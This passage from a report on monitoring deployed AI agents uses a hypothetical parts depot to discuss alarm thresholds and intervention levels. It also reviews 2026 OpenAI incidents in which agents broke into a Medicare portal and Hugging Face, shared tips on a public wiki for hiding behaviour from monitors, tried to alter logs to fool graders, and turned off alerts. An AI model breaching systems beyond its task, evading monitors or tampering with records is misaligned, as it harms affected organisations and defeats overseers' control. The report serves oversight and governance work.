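C-Trace raised no false alarms in 400 ordinary dialogues when its labels were perfect, but that sample is too small to show that the true rate is zero. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%, which would mean up to about 75 false alarms in 10,000 daily runs.

A new agent has no history, so MI9 borrows a baseline from agents with similar goals where it can. Otherwise, it starts with conservative thresholds and refines them as data accumulates. It continues to adapt the thresholds to past variation, which reduces needless alarms when demand changes with the seasons but could also hide slow drift. If the agent orders 1% more each week, the baseline may rise too. The depot should therefore also compare the agent's behavior with a frozen copy of the original baseline, perhaps once a month.

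Some thresholds are set by judgment rather than statistics. Somebody chose $10,000 as the most the agent may spend alone, and data could not show that $11,000 is the correct limit. Ferrando says that his limits of six and three steps are illustrative and that each deployer must derive its own. *Continuous RAI Validator*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lets a team configure how often the monitor checks and which conditions send an alert. CSIRO says one drawback is that some risks are hard to quantify. One such risk is that the bus company's agent shares out repair jobs unfairly. The company's managers would have to agree on what fairness means before a program could measure it.

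### From an alert to a full stop

The mildest response is an alert, which lets the agent continue while a person investigates. Alerts suit drift, which can occur without any single run being at fault. MI9 treats drift as a risk factor that can lead to closer monitoring or human review, whereas a broken rule can trigger intervention directly.

Requiring approval goes further, because the agent's action waits until someone approves or rejects it. This works only if the monitor sits between the agent and its tool. As Ferrando points out, a monitor that only receives a report after the agent has acted can't block that action.

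The depot can also cut the agent's permissions. Without access to the ordering tool, the parts agent could still query the warehouses, forecast demand and draft orders for a clerk to place. MI9 can swap a tool for a read-only version, or let the current task finish but prevent the agent from starting new plans. If the parts agent has delegated work to a freight agent, the monitor may have to withdraw the freight agent's permissions too. Otherwise it could keep booking flights under authority the parts agent no longer has.

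Rolling back means trying to undo what the agent did. This is easy for a database entry with a saved earlier version, and harder for anything outside the depot's own systems. Once the gearboxes are on a lorry, cancelling the order takes a new request, which the supplier may refuse or charge for. Rollback must also cover the agent's memory, including its note about ordering in threes.

Termination is the most severe response, and MI9 reserves it for critical violations that milder measures fail to contain. One step below that, MI9 can move the agent to an isolated environment where tools return realistic but simulated replies. Investigators can then observe what the agent does next without risk to anyone. But the agent may report to a clerk that it has ordered brake pads when no order exists, so the depot must tell the clerk that the agent's actions are now simulated.

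The depot also has to decide what happens if the monitor crashes or takes too long. A fail-open design lets the action proceed, and a fail-closed design blocks it. Blocking is sensible for gearboxes, which can wait for an officer, but it could be disastrous for the kind of agent Flehmig and colleagues describe, which detects hydrogen leaks and starts the ventilation.

### When stopping does harm

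The same problem arises when the monitor works properly. An interrupted task may be more dangerous than one that was finished or never started. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which might be stopped after it buys an asset but before it makes the trade that protects against a fall in the asset's price. At the depot, the parts agent might cancel an order with a late supplier and then lose its permissions before placing the replacement order. The depot would have no brake pads on the way, and the agent's last recorded action would look proper.

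This is more obvious in physical systems. If the household robot freezes on the front porch, the stove stays on. One driving rule that o1 wrote for AgentSpec made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. The human-written rule instead adjusted the car's following, yielding and overtaking distances, which is closer to what a careful driver would do.

In ProbGuard's household tests, when the monitor responded to danger by prompting the agent to reconsider, unsafe behaviour fell by 65% and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. The strictest version, which halted the agent, cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with prompting. Halting is worth the lost tasks if the danger is a fire, but probably not if it is a minor problem such as surplus seat covers.

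The depot can limit the damage by deciding in advance where the agent may safely stop. If the agent has already cancelled an order, for example, the depot might let it finish placing the replacement, as long as that order is within the spending limit, and then halt it. The depot also needs someone who can take over. For the parts agent, a clerk with a list of completed actions and a telephone may be enough. A trading agent needs a trader who understands the open positions and is available when the alarm goes off.

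## How has monitoring worked in practice?

The most detailed accounts of monitoring concern agents that a developer was testing, and less is public about agents in ordinary use. The evidence comes mainly from a military pilot in 2022, workshops that NIST held in 2025, and a series of incidents at OpenAI in 2026. In the two best-documented incidents, usable records existed all along, but people either didn't look at them for weeks or investigated an alert and let the agents continue.

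### Eleven vendors in 2022

Eleven vendors with active prototypes piloted the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets in 2022. According to the Unit's review of that year, in many cases the Department of Defense had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a vendor's performance once a system was in use, so it depended on vendors to monitor themselves. A lack of money for monitoring made this worse.

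If the depot relied on self-monitoring, the provider of the parts agent would count the split orders, decide how many were too many, and report the result to the depot, which would be deciding whether to renew the contract. The provider might do all of this honestly, but the depot couldn't check because it would have no count of its own.

The Department also had trouble finding out how vendors ran and maintained their models. Most vendors that reached the deployment stage were hesitant or slow to share this information unless the government specifically required it. Many had given low priority to tools for observing and explaining a model's behaviour, because the tools were hard to add to existing software or because the vendors lacked the staff. Some vendors' first worksheet answers were so short that the Unit could not meaningfully assess whether the program complied.

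The Unit added that, to its knowledge, nobody in the defence establishment had yet audited a deployed AI system. As a small buying office, it might not have heard about every audit, especially classified ones, but it would probably have known if audits were routine.

The sample of eleven vendors is small, and the Unit reviewed its own process, mostly using words such as "often" and "rarely" rather than counts. But the Unit's specialists gave these projects unusually good support, so programs without that help probably did no better at monitoring.

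The Unit recommended technical standards for audits and monitoring, training for auditors, and a central store of monitoring tools that programs could use at little or no cost. It suggested that CDAO host the tools and was already working with the Navy to buy some. CDAO's 2023 toolkit partly addressed these recommendations by including questions for teams about budgets and audits.

It is hard to say how much has changed since. GAO's October 2026 findings on CDAO's vacant posts and on officials' uncertainty about monitoring suggest that the shortage of people persists. However, GAO audited an oversight office's plans and staffing, not fielded systems, so its findings don't show how many deployed systems anyone has examined.

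### What practitioners told NIST

Similar complaints came from a much wider group in 2025. For NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues held three workshops: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 people through NIST's AI Consortium. They report a total of over 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216.

Nobody recorded the sessions. Staff took notes and kept the chat logs and shared documents, so the quotations in the paper are only near-verbatim. The review of research stopped at June 2025, a year before the incidents described below.

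This method is good at finding problems but can't measure how common they are. A difficulty that five people mention might affect every deployer or only those five. The results also depend on who takes part. At the largest workshop, about 84 participants identified themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, though they could choose more than one role.

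Several participants mentioned the cost of monitoring, and some said that long agent tasks particularly strained resources. One said that vendors needed customers to want monitoring, because customers otherwise had no incentive to pay for the extra feature. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction by Baker and colleagues that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs, a "monitorability tax", so that people can still monitor their agents. The provider of the parts agent would save money on every run by choosing a cheaper model that is harder to monitor, but the depot would notice the disadvantage only when it had to investigate something.

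Participants saw few incentives to report incidents, since much of the relevant information is proprietary and some of it is embarrassing. One asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. The Defense Innovation Unit has a similar worry about self-monitoring, though these participants were discussing civilian settings.

Hiring was another difficulty. One participant thought that an organisation without enough AI experts would have "blind spots and overconfidence" because it couldn't decide well what to monitor. Others described vendors releasing new features so quickly that deployers struggled to check each one against policy before it went live. The Pentagon's plan to field new models within 30 days of release would make these checks harder.

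Even a well-staffed team can choose the wrong measure, and participants named two reasons. The first is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people are pressured to improve it. If headquarters judged depots by how few alarms they had, an officer could improve the figures by raising the alarm threshold. The second is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easiest to get. A depot can measure the response time of its warehouse databases with almost no effort, but finding out whether officers read the orders they approve takes much more work.

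Rao and colleagues cite an exercise, described by Shah and colleagues, in which teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the model's training data, and the team without that access failed. The model was not deployed, but deployers usually lack that access too.

Participants also criticised how people learn from failures. One said incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and each public incident database has its own criteria. People may therefore learn nothing from a fault that no journalist hears about. The opposite problem arose in 2026, when journalists covered a series of failures at one company very closely.

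### Four cases from 2026

All four cases in the table involve OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. This reflects what OpenAI and others have published about the company, and doesn't mean other companies monitor their agents better.

| Case | What the agents were doing | When it happened | Who noticed first | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | An internal test | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Late September |
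| Hugging Face | Internal security tests | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Long-running model | Limited internal use | Before 20 July | OpenAI | 20 July |
| Public wiki | Unclear | By June | The site's moderators, by June | September |

An agent under test works on tasks the developer sets to train or measure it, sometimes with safeguards deliberately off, so we can't use its failures to estimate how often a customer's agent fails. We can still learn from them about the parts of monitoring that don't depend on whether the agent is under test or deployed, such as whether the records were good enough, how quickly people responded, and how the victims found out.

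### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC), the agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the responsible minister released on 23 November. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the non-public data included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal holds no individual patients' data.

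The delay between the breach and the closing of the portal had four parts.

| Stage | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | The run went unnoticed until OpenAI reviewed its old runs |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | OpenAI checked the facts |
| Email to first reading | About 35 hours | The email sat in a mailbox for tips from the public |
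| First reading to shutdown | About 4 days | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |

Runtime monitoring failed in the first stage, since nobody intervened while the agent was in the portal. But the logging worked, and two months later OpenAI was able to find this run in a review of billions. The company could then describe in its email what the agent had read and mention a small test file the agent had created on the server. Anyone who had examined the same record on 19 June could have warned the agency that day.

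The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI came across this breach while reviewing training incidents, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had become known. Without that attack, the record of this breach might have stayed unread.

OpenAI told reporters that during the second stage it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first has some merit, because a vague warning can take up days of the recipient's time, and people soon ignore warnings from a company that sends too many. But here the wait saved Services Australia very little work, because the agency still had to confirm the weakness with its own testers, which it did within two working days of starting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with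 partial information.

OpenAI took about twice as long as the 15 days the EU AI Act allows for reporting serious incidents, although that limit would not have applied to an unreleased model in Australia.

The email's destination caused less delay than one might expect, because staff checked the mailbox daily. It took longer for the news to reach people with authority. Services Australia rated the incident's impact "low", which was defensible on technical grounds because it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal data. But the rating did not reflect what ministers cared about, which was that a foreign company's AI agent had broken into a government system. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard that same day, after someone in the minister's office asked whether Services Australia had contacted the institute. An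 escalation rule based only on the severity of the damage will miss this sort of case.

The agency's own monitoring had not alerted staff to the breach. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Services Australia had logs, which its staff searched in September to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. Both organisations had records of the breach for weeks before either knew about it.

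The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public product, so the case is weak evidence of how often deployed agents break into systems. But the late notification and slow escalation would have been just as likely with a deployed agent.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking security tests left their test environment and broke into parts of the platform's production systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signals inside the company. The table lists the main ones and the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests.

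| Date | Signal at OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not recognise how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Responders traced it to a security test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
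| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Responders found that agents had compromised the service, took it offline and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The alert of 27 June is the most instructive. The monitor raised an alarm that reached a person, and responders investigated and correctly traced it to an approved security test. In such a test, an agent that is behaving suspiciously is easy to mistake for one that is doing its job. A logistics officer could make the same mistake on seeing three gearbox orders from the parts agent, reasoning that ordering parts is its job.

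Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Judging how serious the mistake of 27 June was would require knowing how many other alerts the same staff handled that month and how many were harmless. If the alert was one among hundreds of false ones, the monitor's false-alarm rate is mainly at fault, but the decision is much harder to defend if staff had only a handful to review.

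OpenAI's list of key events includes no alert from the three days of the intrusion. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the connection on 20 July, when they shared their findings. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also seen the address of an OpenAI server while investigating. Each company had part of the log, and once they talked, they matched the parts within hours. A contract term or shared identifier might have led them to talk on 16 July.

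### Reading 17,600 actions

The records of the attack on Hugging Face were very complete. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of recovering about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face found the actions in the agents' own logs, which were on an outside service the agents had used to run code, and then matched them to its platform's logs. If the outside service had kept no logs, or if nobody had been able to retrieve them, the account would have had large gaps.

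At ten seconds per action, one person would need about 49 hours to read all the actions. Hugging Face grouped them into about 6,280 clusters and used AI models to help interpret them. The Record reports that Hugging Face first tried frontier models, but their safety filters blocked part of the analysis because the material described a real attack. It then used open-weight models, which it could run itself. Deployers that plan to use a model to read traces in an emergency should test beforehand that the model will process them.

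OpenAI checked whether its logs were trustworthy and found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter the record of what they had done, mainly to fool the automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. This result supports the advice to keep an agent's records where the agent can't edit them, although OpenAI might have missed an attempt that succeeded completely.

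### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions. The company had used it mainly on employees' coding agents and much less on research runs such as these tests, where monitoring was most needed.

OpenAI is extending the monitor and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

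The pause rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when tests continued unless someone found a reason to stop them. Under the new rule, an alarm stops the tests unless someone can show that it is false. How much this disrupts testing depends on the number of false alarms, and OpenAI's incident report gives no rate. If the monitor raised 100 false alarms a day and responders couldn't dismiss a fifth of them in time, they would have to pause 20 healthy runs every day, and people would soon ask for exceptions.

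OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the claim is OpenAI's own, and the company had improved its detection of exactly this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen. Even an early page might not have prevented the breach, since the tests continued after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before it.

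Customers' agents run under different conditions from those of the July failure. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the software and instructions of Codex, its coding product. A second model that reviews risky tool calls in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs tested. These results are a good reason not to generalize directly from the July failure to deployed products, but they are less useful for judging a product whose deployer has written its own instructions and turned off the reviewer.

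By 29 October, OpenAI had described a layered monitoring system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The layers are probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation, and finally a human response. This arrangement makes sense given the number of false alarms, because checks that use little compute can cover everything while people see only what the later layers pass on. Agents can undermine such a system, and Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that they did so in two internal coding tasks at OpenAI.

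### A long-running model in limited use

The third case is the closest to monitoring in service. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which the company made available for limited internal use. Under NIST's definition, this use probably counts as post-deployment.

During that use, OpenAI saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and gave users more visibility and control. It also added monitoring of "trajectories", the sequences of actions that a model takes over a run. It restored limited access only after making these changes.

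A monitor that checks each action separately would miss a pattern like the depot's split orders. The longer an agent runs, the more chances there are for individually harmless steps to add up to something harmful.

This case is good evidence that use can expose failures that testing misses, as Flehmig and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds, and that a deployer that starts small can stop before much has gone wrong. OpenAI's response was also a full cycle of monitoring, from observation through a pause to a conditional return to service.

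OpenAI's account is weaker evidence that the new monitor works. OpenAI changed the model, the tests, the users' controls and the monitoring together, so any improvement could have come from any of them. The users also worked inside OpenAI, so they could probably recognise odd behaviour and report it to the right team more easily than a depot clerk could. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the day it linked its test agents to Hugging Face. It had caught one set of failures in a small internal release while missing another in its test environment.

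### When outsiders notice first

In the fourth case, people with no connection to the developer were the first to notice the agents' activity. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a public wiki, where the agents had been sharing tips, including ways to hide their behaviour from human monitors. The site's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI.

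Account names are weak evidence of a link to OpenAI, since anyone can register a name containing "OpenAI". However, the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent links to OpenAI came to the site, and the company later acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". It did so only after Reuters published a story about it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. In the same statement, OpenAI said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend) in training, evaluation and deployment.

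The moderators could see the page edits but not the agents' runs, so they could delete pages but couldn't stop the agents. Whoever ran the agents could have stopped them, but wouldn't have known about the edits unless they were checking which sites the agents wrote to. A deployer can hear about such problems from outsiders by publishing an address for reports about an agent's behaviour, which costs almost nothing. For example, a supplier that receives strange orders from the parts agent may be the first to know that something is wrong.

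OpenAI then set out how it will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour in a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September. It released the framework with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Two days later, an employee in the Australian minister's office who had seen news coverage of the reports emailed Services Australia to ask whether OpenAI would also publish a report on the Medicare breach.

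### The cost of looking back

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI set out to search its old runs for other incidents. Information Age reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. By early October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

Monitoring those runs live would not necessarily have taken fewer resources, because a live monitor also has to process all of that data and somebody has to answer its alarms. But the organisations on the list would have heard much sooner. Like Services Australia, some of them may have had no idea until the email arrived.

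A search like this also depends on how long the company keeps its logs. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's review of its agents' testing goes back to November 2025, about 11 months before Kwon described it to the inquiry. If OpenAI had kept logs for only six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems, a search beginning in October 2026 could have reached back only to April. It would still have found the Medicare breach, but it would have missed nearly half of the period under review.

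## Why are monitoring requirements left open, and what would a checkable one say?

The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is one of the few numbers in the frameworks. Most leave the metric, threshold and interval to whoever runs the system. Drafters have good reasons for this: uses differ, the technology changes quickly, monitoring costs money, and people learn to game a fixed metric. These reasons justify letting each project choose its own values, but they don't justify letting a project run without any.

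### The case for open wording

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) explains that an audit should compare behaviour with pre-existing standards. If the depot's contract only requires the parts agent's provider to "ensure continuous monitoring", an auditor would struggle to prove a breach unless they found no monitoring at all.

The usual defence of open requirements is that uses differ too much for a common standard. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, handles the same problem by sorting services into classes. Its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets separate intervals and deadlines for each class. Agents are harder to sort, since a depot's agent may order seat covers one day and brake pads the next, but the depot could class it by its most serious task.

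The pace of change is a better reason to leave monitoring requirements open. Of the 262 papers on validating agents that Mirto and colleagues mapped, 209 date from 2025 or 2026. Someone specifying a monitoring method in 2023 would probably have chosen tracking drift in input data, where practice is still more mature than it is for agents' behaviour. That method would miss the split gearbox orders.

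FedRAMP's rules have gone out of date in this way. In June 2026, after the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on urgent security updates, FedRAMP (2026) said that the monthly vulnerability scans most of its older certified services relied on were "insufficient". Because the old rule named an interval, readers could tell that the interval was too long, which they couldn't have done if the rule had only required scanning "regularly". Drafters can also give the rules themselves an end date. According to MeriTalk, FedRAMP's 2026 rules are valid until the end of 2028.

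Vendors object to the cost. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) describes resistance from companies that say they lack the resources to fix exploitable vulnerabilities within days. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, replied that such companies should not be allowed to sell to agencies. That is reasonable for a vulnerability that an outsider could exploit immediately. It would be too harsh for an agent that orders seat covers, and applying it everywhere could leave agencies buying only from the largest vendors.

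However, open wording doesn't make monitoring cheaper. Suppose two companies bid to supply the parts agent, and only one includes an analyst's salary in its price. Both can truthfully promise "continuous monitoring", and the depot will probably choose the cheaper bid. Vague wording puts the vendor that intends to monitor the agent at a disadvantage.

Fixed metrics do encourage gaming, and an agent may game them without any person being involved. The parts agent saved a note about ordering in threes after a permission check refused its larger order. Richard and colleagues recommend keeping such thresholds from being learned. But a depot can show its thresholds to an auditor without showing them to the agent. When the agent is certain to discover a limit, as it does when an order is refused, the depot can measure the same spending from a second source, such as suppliers' invoices.

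Perhaps the best argument for open wording is that an agent can obey a precise rule while still doing what the rule was meant to prevent. If the contract caps orders at $10,000 per supplier in 24 hours, an agent that orders $9,000 of gearboxes every 25 hours complies, and so does one that alternates between two suppliers. A general duty to watch for harmful behaviour would cover both. A contract should therefore keep the general duty and add specific measures as a minimum. FedRAMP's rules do this by requiring providers to look for vulnerabilities "systematically, persistently, and promptly" and then adding specific numbers.

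### Claim, evidence and argument

Meeting a specific requirement is useful only if it is a good reason to trust the agent. An assurance case sets out that reasoning in three parts: a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence that people have observed, and an argument for why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in use.

One claim about the parts agent might be that it never commits more than $10,000 to a supplier in 24 hours without an officer's approval. The evidence might be 200 test runs in which it stayed within the limit. The depot could then argue that the agent will also stay within the limit in service. But this argument fails once the agent stores its note about ordering in threes, because the depot is no longer running the agent it tested.

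A better argument relies on the gateway. Every order must pass through it, and engineers have tested that it holds any order that would exceed the limit. This argument remains valid when the agent's memory contains a new note, or even when the agent runs on a new model, because it doesn't depend on what the agent decides to do.

Richard and colleagues are mainly concerned with unexamined arguments, which can leave a project with many good test reports but little reason to trust the deployed agent.

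### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, to compile the 240 testing practices in their August 2026 study. They counted a practice only if the source made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They then examined what each method assumes about the system and identified eight assumptions. The examples in the table apply these assumptions to the parts agent.

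| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How the parts agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | Behaviour falls into classes, so one test can stand for many cases | Two $9,000 orders look alike, but one is routine and the other is part of a split |
| Specifiable inputs | Testers know in advance what the system will receive | The agent chooses which supplier catalogues to read |
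| Fixed connections | The set of tools and services is settled before deployment | The agent finds a freight agent and starts using it |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | One misread stock figure changes every later step of the run |
| Current evidence | Results hold until somebody declares a change | A saved note changes later runs, but the version number stays the same |
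| Stable objective | The goal stays as it was when testers designed the test | The agent begins to avoid refusals instead of just stocking parts |
| Composability | Tests of the components are a reliable guide to the whole | The parts agent and freight agent each pass, then together send seat covers by overnight flight |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has time to step in | An officer approves orders after two seconds |

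The assumption about current evidence matters most for monitoring requirements. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent keeps track of the ships in an area while officers change watch. It passes on its own inferences along with the original observations, and the incoming officer can't tell them apart. The software hasn't changed, so ordinary practice doesn't call for a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the earlier test results valid, but it would also remove the ability that made the agent useful.

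This is also why some evidence can come only from deployment. The notes the parts agent will hold after six months depend on how suppliers behave during that time. Testers can invent notes, but they can't know how closely these resemble the real ones until the real ones exist. The same applies to the outside services the agent will find and the habits officers will develop when approving its orders.

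### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims: three on whether testers can specify the system, three on whether it stays stable, and four on groups of agents.

| Claim | What someone must show | A candidate method and its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission | The agent is trusted only for a stated role and context | Sample scenarios from a declared operating domain, as carmakers do; a battlefield is harder to describe than a road |
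| Correct path | Reviewers can spot an unsafe plan behind an acceptable result | Use a model to judge each step; its verdict can change when someone rewords its instructions |
| Enforceable limits | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules first | Block forbidden tool calls; a mission goal is vaguer than a rule that software can check |
| Discrimination | Real change stands out from normal variation | Repeat runs from one starting state; average success can hide local instability |
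| Diagnosis | Investigators can find the cause and tell adaptation from drift | Replay runs with altered memory; few systems record where each memory came from |
| Correction | A correction reaches every copy of the old information in time | Trace and repair whatever relied on it; harm can build up before the last copy changes |
| Composition | Confidence in single agents is established again for the group | Attack the whole group in tests; no common protocol is public |
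| Interfaces | Testers can observe and probe messages between agents | Distort messages and watch the effect; early work covers only some kinds of distortion |
| Attribution | Investigators can trace a failure to its origin and see how it spread | Plant faults where one agent hands over to another; a plausible but wrong message may pass |
| Emergence | People detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group | Score changes in the group's behaviour; nobody has validated the thresholds |

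The study cites two results that show why the group needs claims of its own. In one experiment, attackers got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time from either model alone. In another comparison, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a tester who ran each design once could easily have mistaken chance for an improvement.

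The depot could support the claim about enforceable limits now, with a gateway and a few drills. The claim about diagnosis is harder to support because the depot would need to record the source of every note when the agent writes it. If it starts recording sources only after a problem appears, it will be too late to diagnose that problem.

### Evidence that expires and has an owner

Where no method can supply the evidence, the study proposes to govern the remaining uncertainty in two ways. The evidence carries conditions under which it stops counting, and a named authority takes responsibility for what nobody knows. Richard and colleagues collect several mechanisms for this from other fields:

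- The operator keeps a frozen copy of the system as certified and periodically gives it a sample of live tasks. A growing difference between its answers and those of the working system reveals the effect of accumulated memory.
- A measured change in behaviour reopens the approval, even if no one has declared a new version. Aviation and nuclear power provide the model.
- A screening rule determines which old evidence remains valid after an update.
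- A change control plan authorises a limited range of modifications in advance. According to Mirto and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled medical devices.

The frozen copy would be especially helpful at the depot. If the working agent orders gearboxes three at a time and the frozen copy proposes ordering nine at once, an analyst can look for the note that caused the difference.

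The study doesn't specify how large a change should cancel an approval. It calls this calibration the primary unresolved issue, so even the clearest argument for expiry conditions doesn't supply their values. It also doesn't assess whether any measured value is acceptable, leaving that to the authority that fields the system. The study identifies supervisability as an assumption but examines it only at the point where human instructions enter the system. Evidence on supervisability would require experiments with human operators and a stable measure of the agent's performance against which to judge their reliance on it. This omission is serious for anyone writing a monitoring clause, because most responses to an alarm depend on a person.

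The researchers didn't test any agents, and they found their dozen or so interviewees through personal contacts. Classified programmes and informal practice may already fill some of the gaps, so the study can't show whether any particular deployed system is adequate.

### Cloud services under FedRAMP

FedRAMP's rules on vulnerabilities become mandatory on 7 December 2026, about six months earlier than planned because of CISA's directive. Providers that don't follow them have until 7 March 2027 to comply under a corrective action plan. FedRAMP will then revoke the certification of any that still don't comply. The table gives some of the intervals, from class A (the lightest obligations) to class D (the heaviest).

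| Task | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for vulnerabilities in components likely to drift | 3 months | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
| Check a sample of similar automated components | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| Reduce a vulnerability of the highest impact that attackers can probably exploit over the internet | 4 days | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |

Providers "should" do all of these things. The word allows justified exceptions, but an auditor can still ask a class D provider why a 12-hour job took two weeks. Some intervals are compulsory. For example, providers must check the status of non-machine-based components at least every three months.

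Another compulsory rule, from FedRAMP, would suit agents well. It requires providers to treat a failure of their detection process as a vulnerability in itself. Under a similar rule, if the depot's monitor crashed, somebody would have to report and repair the fault even if the agent made no mistakes while the monitor was down.

FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires providers to issue a report every three months covering changes, planned changes, incidents and lessons learned. A provider with no reportable incidents must attest to that. Agencies must review each report. Most existing certifications come under these rules in 2027. However, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) advises agencies to review the separate vulnerability reports at "appropriate and reasonable intervals", so what agencies must do is still partly open.

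A precise rule can also measure the wrong thing. For providers on an older monthly process, FedRAMP lists missing a single monthly meeting with customers as a trigger for corrective action. Anyone can verify whether a meeting took place, but a provider could host all twelve in a year and still run an insecure service.

The rules on changes transfer least well. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) lists adding a model to an approved AI service as an example of an "adaptive" change if it doesn't expose federal data to new services. The provider must notify its customers within ten business days after finishing the change. If the parts agent switched to the new model immediately, a depot with 50 runs a day could complete 500 before it was notified. A new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way requires at least 30 business days' advance notice. Basing notice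 on how a change affects federal data makes sense for protecting that data, but a new model can forecast badly without exposing any of it.

A central office also could not set response times for agents' faults as easily as FedRAMP does for vulnerabilities. A flaw in widely used software is a flaw for every customer, but whether an agent's action is a fault can depend on the customer's own rules. For example, three $9,000 orders are a fault at a depot with a $10,000 limit and ordinary business at one with a $50,000 limit.

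### Recorders in automated vehicles

Vehicle rules are more specific about records. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. It requires a recorder that stores a fixed list of events, including when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or severe failure. Each record has a date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use.

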